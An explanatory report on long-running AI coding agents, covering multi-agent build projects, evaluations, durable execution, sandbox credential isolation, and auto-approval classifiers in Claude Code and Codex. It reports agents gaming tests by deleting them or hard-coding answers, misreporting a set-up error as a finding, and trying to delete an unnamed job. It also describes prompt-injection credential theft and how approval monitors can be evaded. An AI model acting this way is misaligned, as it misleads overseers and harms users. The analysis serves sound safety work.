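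Two of Cursor's other experiments are closer to ordinary software work. In one, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from the Solid web framework to React, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed the automated checks but still needed careful review when Lin wrote about it. In the other, a long-running agent made video rendering in an upcoming product 25 times faster. The video work is better evidence of usefulness than the browser because Cursor merged the code for a real product.

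### Anthropic's C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini ran each agent in its own sandbox in a Ralph loop, a script that keeps restarting the agent. The agents had no internet access, although the model had presumably seen the code of existing compilers in training.

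Carlini's agents also used locks, with more success than Cursor's. To claim a task, an agent created a small text file named after it, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second choose another. Each lock covered one task, so agents didn't have to queue to update a common list, which may be why the method worked here. With no planner, the agents usually took the next obvious problem, and there were enough of these for everyone as long as hundreds of separate tests were failing.

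This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel is one large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got them working in parallel again with the help of GCC, a long-established compiler known to handle the kernel correctly:

1. The test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler.
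2. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in that selection.
3. If it failed, the test program switched some of the selected files to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the location of the bug.

Different agents could then fix different bugs in different files.

Carlini says the agents worked without active human intervention, but he put most of his own effort into the environment they worked in. He found test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When the agents began breaking existing features nearly every time they added a new one, he added stricter automatic checks on each change. Because the model can't tell time and would run tests for hours, he also added a fast option that runs only 1% or 10% of them. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) rightly qualifies the claim of autonomy in its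 title.

The 16 agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions over the two weeks. Even if they all worked around the clock, the average session can't have lasted much more than 2.7 hours. So the project is evidence that a harness can turn many fairly short sessions into a large program, but it provides little evidence about how long one session can stay coherent.

The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, as well as the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It also has serious defects:

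- It relies on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which perform the last steps of producing a program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.
- With all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all of them off.
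- It fails to build some projects, so it can't simply replace an existing compiler.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these but didn't fully succeed. New features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus could do.

*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises an outside review of the compiler's code by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler projects LLVM and Clang. Lattner was generally impressed. He thinks AI coding automates implementation and so makes design and stewardship of the code more important.

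### A physics solver

The compiler's many separate tests suited a team of agents. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) chose a task that is hard to divide. He asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the statistical properties of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. A small error in an early stage of the calculation subtly shifts everything after it, so he thought a single agent working through the stages in order, with subagents when needed, would do better than a team.

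The new version had to match the results of CLASS, a widely used solver, and also be differentiable, meaning that it can calculate how its outputs change with each input. This makes fitting a model to telescope data much faster. Mishra-Sharma, an Anthropic researcher who has only a general knowledge of the field, worked out a plan with Claude and then followed progress from his phone. The agent logged its results and failed approaches so that later sessions wouldn't repeat them.

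After a few days, the solver agreed with CLASS to better than 1% across its main outputs. The target was 0.1%, the usual level of agreement between CLASS and the other standard solver. Mishra-Sharma acknowledges that the new solver isn't accurate enough in some conditions and isn't ready for production use. Using the agent may still have saved a lot of time, since experts had spent months or years on differentiable solvers with only some of CLASS's features.

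For a while, the agent tested its code at only one set of physical parameters, so it would have missed any bug that appeared only at others. It also spent hours on mistakes that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. A non-cosmologist who checks in occasionally can't catch such mistakes that quickly.

### Asana's test migration

Asana's project was the most routine of the four. The company wanted to replace Enzyme, an outdated library for testing web interfaces, with React Testing Library. Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) describes giving a five-sentence Codex goal to up to four agents, each working on a different directory. An engineer checked on the agents every morning and evening. OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) reports that the engineer also reviewed every proposed change.

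The team also tried tracked tickets, a running notes file, subagents and a much longer prompt, but almost all of these made the results worse. The harnesses described in the previous section help agents remember what they have done and agree on what comes next. Here, the agents could see the remaining work in the code, as files that still used Enzyme, and could copy the style of tests that Asana's engineers had already converted. Most human interventions dealt with Asana's own slow or unreliable tools. Some recent internal guidance also still recommended Enzyme, which misled the agents.

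#### Was it really five years and $6 million?

OpenAI contrasts the $12,000 that Asana spent on models and infrastructure with a "previous staffing plan" of five years and about $6 million. In *The Pulse*, Gergely, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, asked Asana's Dan Ubilla how the company had arrived at these figures. Ubilla explained that the migration was a low-priority job that engineers did when they had time, and that they would probably have finished it in five years. No team was going to work on it for that whole period. Engineers had already converted about a quarter of the more than 4,000 files.

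Asana reached the $6 million figure by taking a generous estimate of the time to convert one file by hand, multiplying it by the roughly 3,000 files left, and adding some clean-up work. That comes to about $2,000 per file, or 20 engineer-years in total at the $300,000 a year that Gergely assumes. Airbnb had estimated that converting 3,500 files between the same two libraries would take 1.5 engineer-years, or about $450,000 at the same rate.

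Asana's $12,000 also leaves out a week and a half of engineering time, worth about $9,000. If Airbnb's estimate is more accurate, the agents cut the cost by a factor of about 20 rather than 500. Gergely finds the two weeks credible because Airbnb needed only six weeks for its own conversion with the weaker models of early 2025.

### Why the automatic test matters so much

The compiler agents could check their work against GCC and thousands of existing tests, and the solver agent could check its numbers against CLASS. Asana's agents could run the converted tests and search for any remaining use of Enzyme. Lin describes no comparable reference for the browser, where a judge agent decided whether to continue. The browser's quality is also the hardest to establish among these projects.

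A short calculation shows what such a test contributes. Suppose a project takes 100 steps, and each has a 1% chance of introducing a fault. The chance of finishing without any fault is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now add a test that catches 95% of faults, and assume that the agent fixes whatever the test catches. The chance that a step leaves a fault behind falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance of a clean result becomes

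0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Over 1,000 steps, the chance is practically zero without the test and about 61% with it. Real faults aren't independent and most don't ruin a project, but the example shows why a good test allows a much longer run and why the test has to improve as runs lengthen.

The test also determines what the agents neglect. Carlini warns that the test must be nearly perfect, or the model will solve the wrong problem. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had written a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

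Asana's check could miss bad conversions because the agents were rewriting the tests it relied on. A converted test that passes whatever the product does would count as a success but no longer catch bugs. Asana reports that test coverage improved, and the engineer's review should have caught obvious cases, but breaking the product on purpose to see whether the new tests fail would be a better check.

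When work has no automatic test, a person has to judge the result, and longer runs produce more to judge. The user might still save time if reviewing the result is much faster than producing it. But if the agent makes a wrong decision on the first day of a week-long run, the review may come too late to save the rest of the week's work.

### How agents do on work that nobody picked for a demonstration

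Companies can choose to write about their best projects, so evidence from outside these companies is especially useful. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, including tasks that only a person can grade. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues.

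*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work requiring judgment.

GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the attempts returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Such a mistake would be particularly harmful in a long run, because an agent could spend a week on experiments designed around a result of its own set-up error.

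Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's verdict of "none" partly reflects how it selects tasks. It removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always look unautomated. The tasks also weren't multi-day projects, so the results show how models handle work that is hard to check, not how quality changes as a run gets longer.

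OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finished tasks without human intervention. OpenAI sells agents, but its estimates cover the tasks that its researchers gave to agents in general. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

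The other 54% of the shorter tasks include some that the agent completed after a correction, which don't count as unaided. Such corrections were common earlier in the year. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports, from OpenAI's previous data, that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one. This fits OpenAI's description, in its September report *Research acceleration* (2026), of an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

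OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated between March and October, so better models may explain only part of the improvement. The researchers presumably also held back many tasks they expected an agent to fail, in which case the success rate across all their work would be lower than 46%.

The success rate varied greatly with the type of task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that serves models to users. This complicates the argument about automatic tests, because serving code can usually be tested for correct answers and speed, yet agents mostly needed help with it. A good test is therefore not enough if the task is too hard for the model.

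### Do long runs fail without anyone noticing?

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, the programming coach Jason Gorman (2026) argues that reliable autonomous coding over long periods is highly improbable. He thinks some people who claim to have achieved it are lying, but suspects others haven't noticed that their agents failed. In what he calls "silent failing", an agent declares success on a task it has failed, perhaps after deleting a failing test or writing code that returns exactly the answer the test expects. It then builds the next task on the fault, and the errors compound. Gorman also can't easily rule out that people who believe they left an agent alone steered it without realising.

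Gorman names the browser and the compiler as examples and writes that neither worked. This is harsh but close to what Cursor's own staff said about the browser. It is too strong for the compiler, which built Linux and many other large programs. The compiler's failures were also not silent by the end, because Carlini looked for them and published a list. But Carlini, who used to break into software as a security tester, shares some of Gorman's worry. He is uneasy about programmers releasing code they have never checked themselves. In his experience, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done.

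The best reply to Gorman is a project that went into everyday use. Anthropic (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, the co-founder of Bun, used Claude to translate it from Zig into Rust. Bun runs JavaScript code, has over 10 million downloads a month and is part of Claude Code. The agents wrote a million lines in under two weeks for about $165,000. All of Bun's existing tests passed before Sumner merged the code, and the new version shipped inside Claude Code in June. In one benchmark, Bun's memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609.

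After the merge, the team found and fixed nineteen faults that weren't in the old version. Gorman could fairly count these as silent failures, since every test had passed. But the program was still useful with about one known fault per 50,000 lines, and "broken" would be an odd description of software that so many people run. This account comes from Anthropic, whose employee did the work using its product, though Bun's users would have noticed if it had stopped working.

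Bun is weaker evidence for autonomy. Sumner wrote a rulebook for the translation with Claude, tried it on three files and found two serious problems before running the agents on all 1,448. Whenever the agents kept making the same mistake, the rules were changed and the affected files regenerated. Anthropic says that the rulebook and this trial took more human time than any other part. It also tells readers to run their tests on deliberately broken code before they start, to confirm that the tests fail. This is close to mutation testing, which Gorman says usually reveals faults that agents' users have missed.

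The two sides disagree more about what "reliable" means than about these projects. Gorman can accept that Bun works and still hold that an agent left alone for a week will usually produce something broken. A few successes can't refute that, because companies rarely publish their failed attempts. Anthropic's Mike Krieger, who moved a Python program to TypeScript over a weekend, ran the whole migration three times and deliberately discarded the first two versions to improve the rules. A report that mentioned only the third would have made the process look much more dependable than it was.

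Because Cursor and Anthropic published the code of the browser and the compiler, outsiders can test part of Gorman's claim. They could plant a few thousand small faults in each program and count how many its tests catch. If the tests missed most of the faults, a passing result would be weak evidence that the agents' code was correct.

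## Servers and storage that keep a run alive for hours

A run that lasts for days needs a computer that stays on for days, and a laptop goes to sleep when its owner closes the lid. Cloud servers avoid this problem but have others. In *What we’ve learned building cloud agents*, Ma lists the main ones for Cursor's agents: outages at the model provider, containers that need replacing and whole servers going down.

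Suppose such faults occur at random, once every 50 hours on average, and each one destroys the run. The chance that a run of *t* hours finishes without a fault is e^(−*t*/50). That is 98% for one hour, 62% for 24 hours and only 3.5% for a week. If the user restarts from the beginning after every fault, the expected time to finish is 50 × (e^(*t*/50) − 1) hours. A 24-hour job then takes 31 hours on average, and a week-long job takes 58 days.

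Now suppose the software saves its progress every ten minutes and needs five minutes to find a new machine. Each fault then delays the job by about ten minutes, half spent redoing lost work and half waiting for the new machine. The machines still average 3.4 faults a week, so the week-long job finishes about 34 minutes late.

### Durable execution

In durable execution, software records a program's progress outside the program so that the program can resume after a crash. For example, an agent that crashes while importing customer records into a company's database can continue from the last progress recorded.

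1. The model requests the import of records 1 to 500. The harness writes the request to an event log, which is stored on a different machine.
2. The harness carries out the import and writes the result to the log.
3. The server dies. A supervising service notices and starts a new harness elsewhere.
4. The new harness goes through the log from the beginning. Where a step has a recorded result, it uses that result instead of repeating the step. This is called replay, and it brings the harness back to where the old one stopped.
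5. If a step failed for a temporary reason, such as an outage at the model provider, the harness waits and tries again.

If the server fails after the database has accepted customer records 501 to 1,000 but before the harness has logged the result, the log doesn't show whether the import happened. Repeating the step could create 500 duplicate customers, and skipping it could leave 500 out. An agent can safely repeat a file read or a test, but not an invoice payment. Harnesses usually handle this by attaching a unique label to each request, so that the receiving service ignores a second request with the same label. If the service doesn't support such labels, the agent has to check the database before it tries again.

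At first, Cursor's servers picked up agents and ran them to completion, much as a laptop would. This early version often ran at 90% reliability. The company was about to build its own retry and recovery software when it switched to Temporal, an existing product for durable execution. Ma says the switch alone raised reliability above 99% and that runs can now last days or even weeks.

Ma doesn't say what these percentages measure. If they were the chance of getting through one hour, a 24-hour run would succeed 8% of the time at the old level and 79% at the new one. Even the new level would be too unreliable for a week-long run.

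Long runs also make the harness harder to update, because a new version may not follow the steps recorded in the log it has to replay. Cursor therefore replaced its "eternal" workflows with shorter ones that end after a single task.

### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents is a hosted service, still in beta, that runs agents for other developers. Its first design kept the session log, the harness and the agent's working files in one container, an isolated environment that uses its host's operating system. This was simple to build and let the agent edit files directly, but if the container failed, the session was lost.

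Containers that stopped responding were hard to diagnose. Anthropic's engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find the cause, they had to open the container, which often held a customer's data. Anthropic had also designed the system on the assumption that everything the agent worked on was in the container, so customers with private networks had to connect them to Anthropic's network or run the harness themselves.

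Anthropic then separated the three parts:

- The session log records every event in permanent storage. The harness adds to it with a command called emitEvent.
- The harness keeps nothing that it can't afford to lose. After a crash, wake(sessionId) starts a new one, which fetches the log with getSession(id) and continues from the last event.
- The sandbox is now one more tool. The harness sends it a command and receives text back. If the sandbox dies, the harness passes Claude an error message, and if Claude chooses to retry, the harness can build a new sandbox from a standard recipe.

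Claude therefore has to judge whether to repeat an action that may already have taken effect. Unlike a fixed retry rule, it can check first, but the design doesn't require it to.

The recipe restores only the sandbox's starting state, not files the agent has written since. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says that the service stores sandbox state on its servers and that sessions resume cleanly after pauses, but state is easier to save before a planned pause than before a sudden crash. Customers can also supply their own sandboxes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes sandboxes from the company Daytona that can be paused and restored with their full state.

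The separation also made sessions start faster. Previously, every session waited for a container, even if it never used one. Now the model can begin as soon as the harness has read the log. The median delay before the first token fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile by over 90%. Users notice this most in short sessions, since a few seconds hardly matter in a ten-hour run. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions lost before and after the change, which would be more useful for assessing long runs.

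### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

An agent that works for hours usually needs access to a code repository and often to other accounts. In the single-container design, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the access tokens for these accounts. An attacker only had to use a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the tokens to where code in the sandbox couldn't reach them, because limiting what each token allowed would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token.

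Claude's calls to outside tools now go through a proxy, which identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from a secure vault and contacts the service itself. The harness never receives the credential either.

Claude Code's cloud sessions use a similar arrangement for GitHub. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the sandbox holds only a limited credential, which a proxy exchanges for the user's real one. The proxy also accepts new code only for the session's current branch. But Claude Code has no vault for other secrets. If a user adds an API key to the environment's settings, any command that Claude runs can read it.

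According to *Secrets & Network*, Cursor hides the values of "runtime secrets" from the model by replacing them with a placeholder in the transcript and in tool results. The values remain in the virtual machine as environment variables, where a malicious script could presumably read them and send them elsewhere. Cursor offers short-lived tokens for cloud accounts as a safer option, and its *Capabilities* recommends connecting outside tools over HTTP, which keeps their credentials off the machine.

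None of this stops a misled agent from misusing its access during the run, but a proxy does prevent an attacker from stealing the credential and using it later.

### How long a machine may live

Cursor gives each agent its own virtual machine, which has a separate operating system and so isolates the agent more strongly than a container. Cursor's *Security overview* specifies microVMs, a stripped-down kind that starts quickly. Amazon's AgentCore, which hosts agents that other companies build, also uses microVMs by default. *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports that AgentCore added longer-lived "instances" in August 2026. InfoQ (2026) relays advice to use instances for work that needs more than eight hours, a graphics processor or several agents on one host.

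Users of OpenAI's Codex cloud can resume a conversation later, according to the company's *Codex Manual*. To save time, Codex can start from a cached container with the project's software already installed (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI in Docker*). Developers who build their own agents can instead rent hosted sandboxes from OpenAI.

| Service | Published maximum | Idle timeout | What is saved | Network access by default |
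|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Managed Agents | None | None published | Event history, sandbox state and outputs, until deleted | Unrestricted if created through the API |
| Anthropic: Claude Code in the cloud | None | None published | Transcript, and a disk image of the set-up for about 7 days | Approved domains only |
| Cursor: cloud agents | None | Exists, length not published | Conversation indefinitely, disk snapshots until unused for 90 days | Unrestricted |
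| OpenAI: Codex cloud | None | None published | Conversation, cached set-up | Off once set-up is finished |
| OpenAI: hosted sandboxes | None | 1 hour without activity or keep-alive signals | Files in the outputs folder, at the end of each turn | Unrestricted |
| AWS: AgentCore microVMs | 8 hours | 15 minutes, adjustable up to 8 hours | What the developer stores outside the machine | Set by the developer |
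| AWS: AgentCore instances | 14 days | 15 minutes, adjustable up to 14 days | Environment that can be stopped and restarted | Set by the developer |

The AgentCore figures come from AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, and the network default for Managed Agents comes from dsebastien's *Claude Managed Agents Environments*. Only Amazon publishes a maximum for how long a machine can last. The other companies may still have limits, so their machines won't necessarily last a week.

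Saved state also varies more than the table shows. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes publish output files when a turn ends, so if a sandbox fails in the ninth hour of a turn, that turn's files may be lost. Network defaults also differ between OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex is offline by default because of risks such as prompt injection and stolen code, while the hosted sandboxes allow outbound connections unless the developer restricts them.

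### Machines that disappeared

Cursor now keeps the agent loop, the machine and the conversation separate, much as Anthropic does. Users' complaints on its support forum show what this separation does and doesn't protect. They can't show how common the faults are, because people mostly post on a support forum when something has gone wrong.

*Cloud Agent running for >1 hour just disappeared* describes a failure of a Cursor cloud agent in June 2026. A user, durden, had the agent run a script that imported data in bulk through an API, and after more than an hour the machine vanished. Cursor's staff explained that they had lost the machine and built a new one from a snapshot. The conversation continued, but the import, the terminal sessions and all uncommitted files were gone, and durden found the agent "oblivious" to what had happened. On 6 July, durden lost two more machines. Cursor's systems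 removed the first mid-session, and its replacement stopped responding a few hours later.

The harness treats a script like this as a single step, however long it takes. The log can restore the agent to the moment before the script started, but it doesn't record which customer or product the script had reached. Restarting the script could send the same data twice. Cursor's staff advised durden to save checkpoints inside the job.

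The same applies to code. In muxas's thread *Cloud agent error*, a machine was unreachable for about an hour and came back missing several hours of uncommitted work. Staff suggested telling the agent to "commit and push after each step", which would limit the loss to one step. Cursor later made its agents' machines more reliable, though another user in the thread still had the problem several times a day after the first round of fixes.

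Some faults recur until somebody changes the job, so retrying alone doesn't help. On 15 August, IliasKarim (2026), in *Ultra Cloud Agent VM recycled 4× in 2h (disk wiped)*, reported losing four machines in about two hours and believed he had ruled out an obvious shortage of memory. Cursor's staff found that his job had used up all 16 gigabytes of memory, and the operating system had then shut down the job along with the programs that Cursor uses to control the machine. Each new machine was the same size, so the restarted job could crash it in the same way. The dashboard gave no reason for the replacements, but Cursor was working on displaying one.

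Long coding runs can easily reach memory limits. *Cloud Agent stopped running and could not be restored* describes how harrisonhou's agent ran out of memory while many compiler processes were running at once, and how a Stop or Pause command then cancelled the recovery. Claude Code's cloud machines have about 16 gigabytes of memory, and Anthropic warns that they may stop tasks that need much more. dsebastien gives a limit of 8 gigabytes for Managed Agents.

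A machine can also stop without crashing. Grok Bot is an agent with its own cloud computer, and its users report problems on Cursor's forum. A thread listed by Cursor in November 2026 describes a computer that the host had paused for nine and a half hours overnight and for shorter periods at other times. Such a pause doesn't necessarily destroy any work, but it stops the agent during the hours when people most want it to run unattended. In August, Lip_H reported in *Grok Bot* being unable to reach such a computer for more than 48 hours. In ian_Buswell's thread *Grok Bot desktop on macOS is permanently stuck*, the computer was healthy, but something on the user's own network was blocking the connection. A user who sees only "reconnecting" can't tell whether the run has stopped.

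### Which limits end a run

AgentCore's maximum lifetime is the clearest limit. The timer starts when the machine does, and activity doesn't reset it. When it expires, AWS destroys the microVM and wipes its memory. A later request with the same session ID gets a new machine, so the task can continue if the developer has saved enough to resume it. AWS presents these timers as a way to free unused computing resources, not as a safety measure.

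The idle timeout can shut the machine down sooner. If an agent on AgentCore's default settings asks its user a question at 18:00 and has nothing else to do, its machine is gone by about 18:15, and an answer the next morning reaches a new machine. AWS also limits the connection to the user to 15 minutes for a request that waits for its answer and 60 minutes for a streaming connection, and customers can't raise either limit. The work can continue without the connection, as it does in OpenAI's hosted sandboxes after the user's program closes the stream.

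Anthropic's *Session operations* explains that a Managed Agents session that completes its work becomes "idle" and waits for more. It becomes "terminated" only after an error it can't recover from or when the developer archives it. Reaching a spending cap pauses the work, which resumes automatically when the developer raises or removes the cap. Deleting a session permanently removes its log and sandbox.

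Cursor's agents can end a turn and resume later, when a reviewer comments or a timer goes off. An agent can stay subscribed to such events for up to 180 days, according to Cursor, and each event arrives in the same conversation. After ten attempts to fix failed automatic checks on a pull request, the agent no longer responds on its own to further failures.

Replacing a machine ends any background process that the agent started on it, but instructions in the conversation return with the log. This applies both to instructions the user typed and to any that an attacker planted in a web page the agent read on the first day.

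## Permission modes and automatic approval in coding agents

Keeping a cloud machine on all week achieves little if the agent on it spends most of that time waiting for approval. Coding agents originally asked their users for approval before most actions that could do damage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 720, or about one in 14, would have needed a person's approval. If the prompts came at random, a run of 100 actions would have less than one chance in a thousand of finishing without any.

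A user who starts such a run at bedtime will probably find in the morning that the agent stopped within minutes to wait for approval. Scripted runs of Claude Code have no window to show a prompt in. According to Anthropic's documentation, they start in a mode that refuses every action needing approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance, so the agent keeps going but without some of the tools it needs. In both cases, a user who wants to leave the agent unattended has to let something else decide which actions to approve.

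Many users had already removed the permission checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Almost half of Claude Code's terminal users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any code. Trębacz and colleagues found equally broad rules among a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI. Both companies attribute this to users getting tired of frequent prompts.

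### The modes of Claude Code and Codex

| Who or what approves | Claude Code | Codex | When the user is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Manual mode asks before most edits, commands and network access | Default mode asks when an action would leave the sandbox | The agent waits |
| Written rules | Allow rules, and a "don't ask" mode that refuses whatever they don't cover | Rules for commands that may run outside the sandbox | The agent does what the rules allow |
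| A sandbox | Optional, for shell commands | On by default, without network access | The agent works freely up to the boundary |
| A second model | Auto mode | Auto-review | The agent continues unless the second model keeps refusing |
| Nobody | Bypass mode | Full Access | The agent continues |

Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, according to OpenAI, so most work doesn't require approval. Claude Code's permission modes are separate from its sandbox, and users can combine the two. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because the user has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

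Claude Code also has two modes between asking every time and not asking. In one, the agent can edit project files freely but still asks before running most shell commands. In the other, plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes a plan, then waits for the user's approval before changing anything. Plan mode suits long runs because the user can review the plan carefully at the start and then leave the remaining approvals to auto mode.

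Even in bypass mode, Claude Code still asks before running a command that it recognises as deleting something like the user's home folder. In a terminal, that prompt now has a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers before it ends, the harness refuses the command and the agent carries on with its unattended run.

### From preview to default

Before Anthropic released auto mode, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had started building his own approval system. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes his prototype, which sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically and passed anything sensitive to a person over Slack. Zhou dropped the prototype when auto mode was released.

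Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan. Users had to switch it on, and Anthropic still advised them to use it in isolated environments. It became generally available on 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported on 14 August that the change had taken effect. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, although some were asked once whether they wanted to switch.

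According to *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), an update on 25 September made auto mode the default starting mode on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), current as of 12 November, lists three exceptions that start in Manual mode: scripted runs, agents built with Anthropic's software kit, and organisations using its configuration for US health-privacy law. A developer who starts a long run from a script therefore still has to select automatic approval.

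On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The test data it published with the August announcement cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence for apps where the agent does other kinds of work.

### How auto mode decides

Each action goes through a fixed order of checks.

1. The harness applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt. It ignores allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
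2. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project, where the user can review the changes through version control. A few protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are exceptions.
3. A second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the start of any subagent.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and has to find a safer way to proceed.

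Anthropic illustrates the third step with a case adapted from its incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block the deletion because the user never named the job and it might belong to someone else.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second runs only occasionally.

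Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The harness removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. Prompt injections arrive in tool results, so the harness removes the results too, and a separate program scans them and warns the agent about suspicious text. Without the tool results, however, the classifier can't determine whether the agent read a job's name in a list or made it up.

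After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In March, a scripted run with no user to ask ended at that point. By November, the agent in such a run kept working without the blocked action. This helps anyone who relies on long runs, because a few false alarms can no longer end a run overnight. But Anthropic had introduced the limits as a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something its user wouldn't want, and they no longer stop scripted runs.

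A second weakness grows with the length of the run. If the user types "don't push", the classifier blocks any attempt to push code, but it finds that instruction by re-reading the conversation at every check. If compaction removes the message, the agent and the classifier may both lose the rule at the same time. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any restriction that must hold for the whole run.

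### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review in late April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as changing who reviews the agent's requests, without giving the agent more permissions. The agent works in the same sandbox as before, and a second Codex agent decides whether to approve its requests to act outside it, such as connecting to a website or editing a file outside the project.

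In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Three interruptions instead of 720 fits OpenAI's overall estimate that sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often.

The reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's classifier does, including the agent's visible messages and the results of its tools. It can also look things up without changing anything, so it could check who owns a job before approving its deletion. But hostile text in a tool result can also reach the reviewer, and Anthropic found that its own classifier became worse at catching overreaching actions when given the extra information.

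The agent's turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer may refuse it again.

OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee, and its testers found cases in which the reviewer approved commands it should have stopped. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on it to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. In the snapshot, 93% of actions took place inside the sandbox.

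### How often people miss a dangerous command

Anthropic's case for the new default depends heavily on how poorly people review permission prompts. Claude Code users approved 97% of prompts in the August data and 93% according to the figure Anthropic gave in March. These high rates don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Codex's automatic reviewer, for comparison, approves an even larger share.

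Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But users can reject a safe plan because they want a different design, and a request to run tests gives them much less to disagree with.

For a controlled coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

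The share of dangerous commands that people stopped also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, one prompt for every 14 actions, a user would reach the fiftieth prompt after about 700 actions.

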